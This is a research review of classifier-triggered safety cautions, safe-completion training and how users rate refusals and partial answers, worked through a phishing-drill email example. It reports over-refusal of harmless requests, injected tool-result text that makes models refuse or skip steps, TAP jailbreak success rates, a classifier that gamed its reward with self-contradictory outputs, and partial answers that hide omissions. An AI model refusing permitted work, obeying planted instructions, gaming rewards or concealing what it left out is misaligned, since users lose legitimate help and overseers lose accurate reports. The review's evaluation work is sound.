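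Training a model to reject forged instructions can make it reject real ones. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* warns developers that if they put their own instructions in tool results, Claude may ignore them or flag them as an attack. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can also ignore a genuine system message that comes right after a tool result. A caution instruction could easily end up in that position if a classifier flags something while the model is working through files or web pages.

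Anthropic also says that Claude resists instructions that seem to work against the user, even in a system message, and advises developers to state facts rather than give orders. By that advice, "a classifier flagged this message for phishing" should work better than "ignore what the user says about training". But stating the flag as a fact could lead the model to count the same words twice, once in the user's message and again through the flag. "Help with the drill but leave out the login page" avoids both problems because it doesn't accuse the manager or tell the model to disregard him.

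If a model is wary only of text that loosens its rules, a forged caution in a document or web page that someone other than the user wrote can stop it from doing the user's work. McCauley and colleagues' tests included tool results containing text meant to make the model refuse, change the task or skip a step. The models kept to the user's task in 66.6% of these cases on average. Among the models reported individually, the rate ranged from 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 3.2% for Qwen 3 235B.

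## Experiments on caution instructions triggered by a classifier

In the obedience tests, researchers wrote the added instructions in advance and put them in every prompt. In a triggered system, a classifier determines which requests get an instruction, and in some designs it also writes the instruction. A few research teams have built such systems and compared their answers with those of the same model without the added system.

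Two systems from 2024 are early versions of the idea. *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs* (2024) describes a library of written guidelines and a retrieval model that picks the relevant ones for each query. On a set of risky questions, the top three guidelines included a safety-related one 94.7% of the time, while Vicuna on its own identified the same questions as harmful only 39.0% of the time. A separate component can therefore detect risks that a weak main model misses. But getting one relevant guideline into the top three is easier than correctly judging whether a question is harmful, and a test on risky questions doesn't measure how often the retrieval model picks safety guidelines for harmless ones.

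In *Look Before You Leap* (2024), a separate model writes new guidelines for each query. It identifies the query's possible risks, turns them into suggestions and passes these to the main model. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by an average of 34.17%.

### A classifier that writes advice

Huang and colleagues developed the idea further in Guardian-as-an-Advisor. Their classifier, GuardAdvisor, is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B with extra training. It labels a request "harmful" or "harmless" and adds a short explanation. They used only two labels because one request can combine several risks, which the explanation can describe better than a list of categories. For a harmless request, GuardAdvisor can also add a robustness remark about typos, slang or other noise that might confuse the main model, or an honesty remark if the user wants something the model can't provide,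 such as the current weather in Paris.

The training data, called GuardSet, contains more than 208,000 queries from over 55 public datasets, including school science questions, math problems, toxic comments and jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues gave each query and its existing label to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain in 30 to 100 words why the query raised the concern given in the label. GPT-4o-mini then removed examples in which the label and explanation didn't match. Two people checked a sample of 128 examples. One agreed with all of them and the other with 127.

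DeepSeek-R1 had the label beforehand, so its explanations are justifications of that label rather than assessments of a doubtful case. One of the harmful examples asks the model to play a sex therapist conducting a study, and the explanation describes the research purpose as an attempt to get around content restrictions. A classifier trained on many such examples might also treat "It's for staff training" as an attempt to get around restrictions.

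Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the labels and explanations in GuardSet. This alone made it too cautious, with 97.78% accuracy on harmful queries but only 68.99% on harmless ones. The second stage used reinforcement learning on separate data. The model wrote *K* outputs for each query, and another model gave each output a reward *R* of 1 if its label was correct and its explanation agreed with the label, and 0 otherwise. The training signal for output *k* was its reward minus the group's average:

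*A*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_K)/*K*

If one of four outputs is correct, it gets 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct output more likely and the others less likely. When Huang and colleagues tried a simpler reward based only on whether the right label text appeared, the model learned to get the reward with outputs that contradicted themselves. In one output, the model called a request harmless, then explained that the user wanted to find places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking ages.

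After the second stage, which used more varied and better balanced data, GuardAdvisor was much more accurate than Llama Guard 3 on harmless queries (95.08% compared with 57.08%) but less accurate on harmful ones (85.95% compared with 96.09%). Its average accuracy (90.52%) was almost the same as that of Granite Guardian (90.57%), which gave only a label in this test, so any advantage over existing classifiers has to come from how the main model uses the explanation.

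Suppose GuardAdvisor labels the payroll request harmful and explains, in wording invented for this example, that the user wants a deceptive message impersonating an employer and that the training purpose may be a pretext. Under the soft-gating formula, the system puts the label and explanation before the request and runs the main model again. The model writes a new response instead of revising its first draft.

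The prompt in the paper's appendix uses the opposite order. The manager's message comes first, then a line with the words "the guard model gives suggestions for this query", then GuardAdvisor's output. Because the output is presented as suggestions, the main model can still write the email without a login page. But if the explanation describes the training purpose as a pretext, the main model has a reason to refuse.

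### What the advice did to the answers

Huang and colleagues tested how advice from three sources affected GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model answered queries with and without advice, and an AI judge chose the better answer. Some comparisons were ties.

| Source of the advice | Robustness: advised answer preferred | Robustness: original preferred | Honesty: advised answer preferred | Honesty: original preferred |
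|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.11% | 34.29% | 68.79% | 28.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.11% | 52.16% | 64.02% | 33.60% |
| GPT-4o | 39.48% | 59.08% | 54.47% | 44.14% |

All three sources made the prompt longer, but GuardAdvisor's advice improved the robustness answers and GPT-4o's made them worse. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and the content of the advice matters. GPT-4o's labels were slightly more accurate on average than GuardAdvisor's (91.40%), so a provider that chooses a classifier by accuracy alone could end up with one whose advice makes answers worse.

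However, every query in this comparison was harmless. The robustness queries were ordinary ones with noise added, and a note to ignore the typos is a hint rather than a caution. In the honesty test, Huang and colleagues told the judge to give the most weight to whether an answer states the model's limits, which the advice encourages. A judge given other criteria might have preferred the advised answers less often. The experiment also didn't compare the advice with a fixed note. Using a line such as "ignore typos, and say so if you can't do something" for every query might have worked just as well, without a classifier.

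Huang and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers the main model gave with and without the advice. Their safety argument rests on their proof that limits the added risk of soft gating to the chance of a forbidden answer despite the advice. They call this chance β, and an appendix shows how to estimate it. If the main model fails on a share β̂ of *N* flagged test queries, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

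β ≤ β̂ + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

GuardAdvisor correctly labeled about 2,630 of the 3,063 harmful test queries. With 2,630 queries and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.026, so the upper limit on β would have been only about 2.6 percentage points above the measured failure rate, β̂. The paper doesn't report β̂, but it argues that β should be very small because a concrete explanation makes the main model more likely to begin with words such as "I cannot help with".

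That argument is plausible for harmful requests, but it counts against the claim that advice reduces over-refusal. If an explanation makes refusal more likely for a scammer, it should also do so for a payroll manager whom GuardAdvisor has wrongly flagged. The evidence for less over-refusal is two worked examples: a request for creative writing with romantic content and a factual question about reproductive health. In both, the advised model gave an acceptable answer where, according to the paper, a hard gate would have refused. The paper and its appendices don't report how often the advised model refuses harmless requests that have been flagged, so the two examples may not be typical.

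The delay is better documented. When 0.1% of requests were harmful, the system added 2.7% to the average response time of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3% to that of Qwen2.5-7B. When 10% were harmful, it added 8.3% for Llama and 10.1% for Qwen. For Llama, the figures are consistent with GuardAdvisor taking about 22 milliseconds to read each request and a second run taking about 440 milliseconds for each harmful one.

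That calculation assumes no false positives. If GuardAdvisor wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless requests, which take Llama about 840 milliseconds each, the added time at the lowest rate of harm would be about 7.6% rather than 2.7%. Running the two models in parallel would reduce the added time. Either way, users would hardly notice the delay, so speed is not a strong argument against triggered advice.

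### A second look without a flag

A model that gets advice also gets a prompt to think about risk, and this could improve its answers even if the classifier told it nothing new. An older system provides a way to separate the two effects. Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *PrimeGuard*, used one model as both classifier and main model. As the classifier, it reads 15 safety rules, the request and some worked examples. It then writes a brief assessment, a tip for the answer and one of three verdicts:

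- **No violation:** The main model gets the request with a tip in the spirit of "Answer with maximum utility and accuracy."
- **Potential violation:** The model rereads the request alongside the safety rules and its own assessment, decides how closely to follow the tip, and writes the answer.
- **Direct violation:** The tip is "Politely refuse."

For a direct violation, the paper's formula joins the tip to the request, but the prompt in its appendix contains only the tip. A main model that receives only this two-word tip can only refuse, so this route is close to a hard gate. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It has one template for actions that need changes and another for tasks to refuse. The refusal template instructs the agent to call no tools and to explain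 why it can't comply. A warning passed to the main model as text can therefore still leave it no option but to refuse.

The payroll request seems to belong on the potential-violation route. One worked example for that route is an advertiser who wants to stretch the truth without committing fraud, and the tip is to promote the product's real merits. But in another example, a fictional film scene about a fraud scheme counts as a direct violation. A model that learned from that example could also refuse the manager's request.

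Manczak and colleagues also tested a method called Intention Analysis, in which the model first describes the purpose behind a request and then answers in line with the safety policy. The model does this for every request, without a classifier or routes. The next table compares the two methods with the unguarded models. The harmless requests are the dangerous-sounding ones from XSTest. For the helpfulness scores, GPT-4 graded answers to 200 everyday requests from 1 to 5.

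| Model | Method | Safe answers to unsafe requests | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | None | 60.8% | 0.8% | 4.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Intention Analysis | 97.1% | 0.0% | 4.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | PrimeGuard | 97.0% | 0.0% | 4.29 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48.9% | 0.0% | 3.99 |
| Mistral 7B | Intention Analysis | 97.8% | 6.4% | 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B | PrimeGuard | 97.2% | 10.4% | 4.01 |
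| Phi-3-mini | None | 76.2% | 12.0% | 3.88 |
| Phi-3-mini | Intention Analysis | 97.9% | 48.0% | 3.19 |
| Phi-3-mini | PrimeGuard | 97.9% | 20.0% | 3.74 |

A second look without a flag made the models as safe as PrimeGuard did on this test, so we can't credit the flag with the gain. PrimeGuard gave better everyday answers, probably because most of those requests skipped the second look. Its tip to answer with maximum utility may also have helped. On Mixtral, GPT-4 rated PrimeGuard's everyday answers above those of the unguarded model, which a caution for risky requests wouldn't explain. Neither method was consistently better on refusals of dangerous-sounding requests.

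PrimeGuard protected Mixtral much better than Intention Analysis did against TAP, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the model's earlier answers. When Manczak and colleagues ran TAP on 50 harmful requests, it succeeded every time against unguarded Mixtral, 68% of the time with Intention Analysis and 8% of the time with PrimeGuard. On Mistral 7B, the two defenses were nearly equal, with TAP succeeding 40% and 38% of the time.

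In one of two further tests on Mistral 7B that come close to isolating the effect of the flag, Manczak and colleagues ignored the classifier's verdict and sent every request down the potential-violation route. Unsafe answers fell from 48 to 32 out of about 1,740, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 13 to 5 out of 125. However, helpfulness on everyday requests fell from 4.01 to 3.50. The model handled both dangerous and dangerous-sounding requests better when it reconsidered all of them than when the classifier chose the route. The classifier's contribution was to keep requests that didn't need reconsideration off that route. If this result holds for other models, a provider should have the model carefully reconsider doubtful requests and seldom let the classifier trigger a refusal.

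In the other test, Manczak and colleagues kept the routes but replaced the tip with a fixed line, "Answer in a helpful way." Unsafe answers rose from 48 to 59 and refusals of harmless requests from 13 to 22. This suggests that advice specific to the request reduces both kinds of error, although differences this small could be due to chance. The fixed line wasn't a caution, so the test doesn't compare specific advice with a general warning.

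The worked examples may also have contributed to PrimeGuard's results. When Manczak and colleagues removed the examples that teach the model to choose a route, the share of safe answers on Mistral 7B fell from 97.2% to 84.3%. The competing methods, as the paper describes them, had no such examples. All three models also started out far less safe than GPT-5.2 or GPT-oss-20b did in the tests of always-present prompts, so a current model would have less to gain.

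### Matching the caution to the type of harm

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiRoute*, tested whether using different cautions for different harms, such as phishing and violence, works better than using one caution for everything. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used trained lists of numbers in place of words. A small classifier uses the main model's hidden states to estimate the probability that a request is safe. If the estimate is above 0.95, the main model gets the request unchanged. Otherwise, the system adds a shared caution and a blend of four specialized ones, which cover cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence.

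The classifier gives each type of harm *k* a score *p*ₖ, and the weight of the matching caution is its share of the total:

αₖ = *p*ₖ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)

If the payroll request scores 0.8 for cybercrime, 0.6 for economic crime, 0.2 for privacy violations and 0 for violence, the weights are 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. The system can multiply each caution by its weight and add the results because the cautions are lists of numbers, not sentences. Chen and colleagues trained the cautions on 2,200 examples, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and left the main model unchanged.

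The first experiment compared the shared caution with the specialized blend. On Mistral 7B, 54.0% of answers to risky requests were safe with no caution, 91.5% with the shared caution and 71.0% with the blend. An AI judge rated the helpfulness of the safe answers on a ten-point scale, giving credit for explaining the risk and offering lawful alternatives. The shared caution scored 5.3 and the blend 7.4. On Zephyr, another small open model, the blend also gave more helpful answers than the shared caution but let more harmful ones through. The shared caution tended to produce generic refusals.

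When Chen and colleagues used both together on Mistral, 93.2% of answers were safe and the helpfulness score was 7.4. A provider that writes its cautions in words could copy this structure. The fixed part might forbid anything that helps an attack on real targets, and a phishing flag could add a line telling the model to include the warning signs staff should learn.

To control for the extra input, Chen and colleagues gave all four specialized cautions equal weight in one test, which kept the added input the same length but made it independent of the type of harm. Without the shared caution, 65.2% of answers were safe with equal weights and 69.8% with the classifier's weights, and helpfulness scores were 7.1 and 7.4. Adding the shared caution then raised the safe share by a further 23 percentage points. Most of the gain in safety therefore came from input that was identical for every flagged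 request, and adapting it to the type of harm added fairly little. Some of the shared caution's effect may come from longer input, because the length of the cautions also mattered. With both kinds of caution in use, increasing their total length from 5 lists of numbers to 20 raised the safe share from 78.1% to 93.2%. A further increase to 40 lowered it to 81.6%, perhaps because there was too little training data for so many numbers.

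Over-refusal was also low. On Mistral, HiRoute refused 2.5% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 1.2% for the unguarded model, 18.0% for Zheng and colleagues' trained prompt and 40.5% for another trained prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which lets harmless requests skip the cautions. That is plausible, but the competing prompts were also trained differently. To isolate the classifier's effect, the researchers would have to apply HiRoute's own cautions to every request and count the refusals again. In their closest test, they raised the classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, which sends more requests through the cautions. Safe answers increased from 82.0% to 95.0% and accuracy on school math problems fell from 50.5% to 48.0%, but they don't report how over-refusal changed.

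They also do not report how many XSTest requests the classifier flagged. If it flagged almost none, the 2.5% mostly measures the unguarded model's behavior and is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a manager whose request was wrongly flagged.

The helpfulness scores have a similar weakness, because they come from answers to harmful requests. When a user asked for instructions for a cyberattack, HiRoute gave advice on avoiding phishing, malware and stolen passwords. That is a good reply to an attacker, but a reply like it would not give the payroll manager an email to send. The researchers also compared the AI judge's verdicts with their own on only 20 answers.

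A trigger can also change the main model's hidden state instead of its input, and here the evidence includes the control that HiRoute lacks. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, replaced a hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *f* · α · *v*

where *v* is a direction that makes the model more likely to refuse and α sets the strength of the push. The switch *f* is 1 if the hidden state matches the pattern typical of harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise.

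When the push toward refusal was always on, models refused harmful and harmless prompts alike, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. When a trigger turned it on only for flagged prompts, the open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. The push was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the trigger. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. The method can also spare users who aren't flagged, but because it only makes refusals more likely, it doesn't improve the answers that flagged users get.

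### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here adds a written caution to flagged gray-area requests and compares the answers with those the model gives when the added note is equally long but doesn't flag the request. Such an experiment could give the main model several versions of the same flagged requests.

| Version | What the main model reads besides the request | What it tests |
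|---|---|---|
| No note | Nothing | The model's own judgment |
| Second look | "Read the request again carefully before you answer" | Rereading and a longer prompt |
| General caution | The same safety advice for every flagged request | The wording of a caution |
| Bare flag | "A classifier flagged this message for phishing" | Knowing that a flag exists |
| Specific advice | An explanation written for this request | The classifier's view of this request |
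| Swapped advice | An explanation written for another flagged request | Whether the advice has to fit |

All the notes should be about equally long and appear in the same place. If the general caution works as well as the specific advice, the provider doesn't need a classifier that writes explanations. If the swapped advice also works equally well, the main model is probably reacting to the presence of a warning more than to its content. If the bare flag causes more refusals of harmless requests than the second look, the main model is probably treating the flag as evidence, even when the classifier received only the same text. To test the trigger itself, the researchers could attach the general caution to randomly chosen requests and measure how much it harms ordinary answers.

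The requests would need known senders or detailed background stories, so that graders could separately judge how much an honest manager and a scammer would each gain from an answer. Those two judgments would provide direct estimates of *r* and *d* in the cost model for flagged requests. The test would also have to be larger than PrimeGuard's, for which Manczak and colleagues used 125 harmless XSTest requests. By a standard calculation, about 690 harmless flagged requests per version would be needed to reliably distinguish an over-refusal rate of 10% from one of 15%. Fewer might be enough if every version were tested on the same requests.

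A provider could run this test on its own flagged traffic, which probably includes many harmless requests. Outside researchers can't see that traffic, but they could run a public classifier such as Granite Guardian on realistic requests and keep the ones it flags. Yang and colleagues' 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests would be a reasonable start, but they are far too few to measure a small difference.

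## Experiments on partial answers and on how users receive them

A model that already answers gray-area requests with care may not need a caution instruction, or a classifier to decide when to add one. OpenAI trains models to do this with a method it calls safe completion, which rewards a model for helping as much as it safely can. If the training works well enough, adding a caution instruction to the payroll request would make little difference.

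### Training on the answer instead of the request

Earlier safety training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. A small change in wording could therefore determine which response users got, whatever their intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of a question about the electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could be innocent because such charges are used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had the older training, worked out the figures. It refused when the researchers reworded the question to begin "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

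GPT-5, which has the newer training, declined to give the figures even for the more innocent wording. It pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. The model then chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that offers an alternative. The researchers discard unsafe answers and train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt. The policy works much like a caution instruction, but training makes its effect permanent.

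In the second stage, the model writes new answers and learns from their scores. One scoring model rates safety from 0 (a serious violation of the policy) to 1 (no violation), and another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The invented scores below show how this would work for the payroll request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
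| Email, fake login page and advice on spam filters | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Email and a sheet of warning signs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a few hints about spam filters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The partial answer scores far higher than the refusal or the full attack kit. But the response in the last row scores slightly higher than the partial answer, so training will encourage small leaks if the safety score deducts too little for them. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for a refusal or a useful alternative, so a refusal can score higher than the one in the table.

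OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, a model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for a crime. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed or targeted instructions. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should withhold even information that it would give to others.

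### How the trained models compared

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers. They counted helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, only for safe answers.

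| Type of prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points safer and more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points safer and more helpful |

On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that educates the user about safety scores 2, so a model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help" with an explanation of the risks. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts therefore doesn't mean that attackers got more of what they wanted. The dual-use row is more relevant to gray-area queries. In the controlled comparison on dual-use prompts, the new training prevented some harmful answers and made the safe ones slightly more useful.

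The remaining failures also became less severe. The researchers tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, but the new training raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

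The one setback was that the controlled model with the new training was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illegal activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably minor, in which case *r* in the cost model could still have fallen.

Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other answer more helpful in 30%. When comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3 in 32%.

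This is better evidence than any provider has published for a triggered caution, because the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training. But OpenAI was testing its own method, and its baseline was a refusal-trained model with no added guidance, so the results don't show whether safe-completion training would beat a refusal-trained model given a good caution instruction.

### A partial answer to the payroll request

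The test of whether an answer makes a harmful act materially easier has to be applied separately to each part of the training exercise. The table is one way to do this.

| Part of the exercise | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An email from the payroll department of an invented company | Yes | Staff need a realistic example, and a scammer could easily write or copy one |
| Warning signs, such as a false deadline and an odd sender address | Yes | Staff have to learn to notice them |
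| A sheet that explains the signs and how to report a suspicious email | Yes | It helps the manager and is of no use to a scammer |
| A marked space for a link to the company's training page | Yes | The manager's training software can supply the page |
| A working login page that records passwords | No | It would complete an attack |
| Advice on getting past spam filters | No | The manager can ask his IT department to let the email through |

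An honest manager can get both missing parts, or do without them, through people who know who he is, while a scammer can't ask the company's IT department for help. Where this is true, leaving something out hinders the honest user much less than the dishonest one, as a low *d* and a low *r* require.

The answer could end with a line such as "I've left out a login page and advice on mail filters; your IT team can help with both." In its reply about fireworks, GPT-5 similarly told the user what it wouldn't provide.

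### Can the safe part still help an attacker?

A partial answer may help an attacker more than it seems to. A scammer who gets a well-written fake payroll email has one piece of the attack and can look for the fake login page elsewhere. He can learn what to exploit even from a general explanation of why such emails fool people.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern on 20 models. GPT-5.4 wrote 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers for harm and helpfulness.

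High-level answers that stayed on the original topic made up 22% of the responses to dual-use prompts. The grader judged 58% of these answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. More than half of the responses turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, and only 19% of those were unsafe. Outright refusals were very rare.

This counts against part of OpenAI's method, which describes a safe completion as "high-level, non-operational" guidance. For the payroll request, a high-level answer would explain that phishing emails rely on urgency and familiar senders. That would teach a novice scammer something but give the manager nothing to send. The answer in the table is more useful to the manager than to a scammer because it provides a concrete email for a drill, with the warning signs left in.

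However, Uppaal and colleagues didn't assign the types of answer at random. A model may give a vague answer mainly when a request looks dangerous, and may find a safer task mainly when one is easy to find. Some of the difference between 58% and 19% could therefore come from the prompts. The grader's harm ratings on dual-use prompts also differed from those of four student annotators by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the annotators differed from one another by 0.56. When the grader and annotators disagreed, the grader mostly rated answers as less harmful, so the true unsafe rates could be higher. This comparison covered answers from only one model.

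The disagreement about leakage is partly about how much help counts as leakage. Under the grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), an answer fails if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. An incomplete answer fails if it names methods precisely enough to narrow the search, even with a reminder to "use responsibly". A strict grader could fail the payroll email under this rule, since a finished email saves a scammer some time. OpenAI's policy would probably allow it, because writing the email is the easy part of the attack.

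Partial answers can vary even more in biology. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly helped with at least 10% of them. This partial help ranged from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection toward harmless information, so the number of partial answers doesn't measure safety.

One reply to the leakage objection is that refusal-trained models often leak more. They don't refuse every dual-use prompt, and when they accept one they answer in full, as o3 did with the fireworks question. OpenAI's controlled comparison supports this reply. The reply is weaker for requests that a hard gate would always block, because any partial answer then gives an attacker something he wouldn't otherwise have had. That difference could be decisive for the most severe harms, which is why OpenAI's method keeps refusal as an option.

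Neither stage of the training addresses someone who collects pieces of information over many requests, because the reward applies to one answer at a time. The investigators in GAO's covert tests built usable plans from answers that OpenAI mostly considered acceptable. Rewording a request can also produce an unsafe answer. Uppaal and colleagues tested sets of five wordings of the same dual-use request. In 25% of the sets, the answers included both safe and unsafe ones, and in another 21% all five were unsafe. On average, someone who tried every wording would have got at least one unsafe answer in 47% of the sets.

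GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model in the test, had the best average score for safety and helpfulness combined, at 0.56 out of 1. Its average safety score was comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, although GPT-5.4 was more consistent across the three versions of a task. These results are less favorable than OpenAI's own, but the prompts are synthetic and the grader used a different standard.

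### When the user doesn't know what is missing

A partial answer can also mislead an honest user. Suppose the model deliberately makes the payroll email clumsy and doesn't tell the manager. Nearly all the staff spot the fake, and he reports that they are well prepared. If the model had refused, he would at least have gone to someone else for a proper test.

The obvious remedy is for the model to tell the user what it left out. Anthropic's reason for not revealing which cues led to a child-safety refusal doesn't apply to a missing login page, because a scammer can already see that the page is missing. The model needs to state an omission when the user can't see it, as with a weakened email or a missing step in a procedure.

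Telling users that an answer leaves something out has a drawback if it makes the answer read like a refusal. The size of this drawback is unclear, because the main experiment on how users receive partial answers used only answers that did not mention their omissions.

### How people rate refusals and partial answers

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how people judge a model's refusals. One study covered requests that the model was technically unable to fulfill, and the other covered requests that its social policies ruled out. The studies compared four styles of refusal: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief refusal significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated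 the diverting style.

*Let Them Down Easy!* added partial answers to the comparison. Its researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person made eight requests to chatbots and rated every answer on several seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 rated answers. The researchers supplied the wording of each request and a motive, which was benign in half the cases and malicious in the rest. For example, a participant might ask "How do vaccines work?" as a medical student, or as someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful.

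GPT-4o had written five answers to each request in advance: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a related topic, a partial answer and a full answer. Half of the participants got full answers to their benign requests and one of the other four types for their malicious ones. For the other half, it was the reverse. The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression results.

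| Answer | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A partial answer scored 1.42 points lower on helpfulness than a full one, and a direct refusal scored 3.68 points lower. As in Wester and colleagues' studies, people liked the direct refusal least. Redirection did less well than in those studies, scoring about the same as an explained refusal on satisfaction and lower on transparency.

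The type of answer explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the assigned motive explained 0.04%. Participants who were pretending to want something harmful still rated the chatbot higher when it gave it to them. They may not have stayed in their roles, and the researchers had no way to check. But if the result is right, providers can't use user ratings to judge whether an answer was safe to give, and training models on such ratings alone would teach them to comply even with harmful requests.

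The figures don't clearly support the researchers' further conclusion that refusals bothered people with malicious motives more than people with benign ones. The regression includes a variable for whether the chatbot responded as the motive deserved, but the motive and the type of answer together completely determine that variable, so its coefficient can't be separated from the others. When the coefficients are added up, a direct refusal lowered helpfulness by 4.05 points for people with benign motives and 3.30 points for people with malicious motives, compared with a full answer. For a partial answer, the drops were 1.56 and 1.28 points.

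The figures for benign motives allow a rough estimate of *d*, the share of the benefit that a harmless user loses. If a direct refusal is worth nothing to the user, a partial answer loses 1.56 of the 4.05 points at stake, so *d* is about 0.39. By the condition *r* + *d* < 1, a partial answer would have to prevent more than about 39% of the harm to do better than refusing at random. The study couldn't test this because its requests were innocuous. A full explanation of how vaccines work, for example, isn't dangerous, so a partial one has no harm to prevent.

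These partial answers also differed from the kind that OpenAI trains for, because the researchers told GPT-4o to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and not to mention any limits. A focused answer, such as a payroll email without the login page, could lose less than 39% of the benefit. Participants still rated the vague answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason (4.41 compared with 4.25), perhaps because they took an answer that sounded cooperative to be an open one. High ratings may partly reflect that people didn't notice an unstated omission, so they don't show that it is harmless.

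The ratings also can't show how much lower users would rate a partial answer if it said what it left out. Redirection, unlike a partial answer, openly declines the request, but it also contains less of what the user asked for. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to compare the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying what was left out.

The benefit of a partial answer also depends on the kind of refusal it replaces. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% of them had identical wording. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, so the explained refusal is probably a fairer comparison today. It trails the partial answer by 1.66 points on helpfulness, compared with 2.26 for the bare refusal.

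A rating taken right after a single answer also doesn't measure what happens next. The manager might rate a partial answer highly and then find that he can't run his drill with it. Someone who rates a refusal at 2 might rephrase the question and get a good answer a minute later, or give up on the product. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in conversations about mental health as experiences that unfold over time, and a person's reaction to the third refusal may matter more there than the reaction to the first. A more informative experiment would give people a real task, let them continue the conversation, and record whether they finish.

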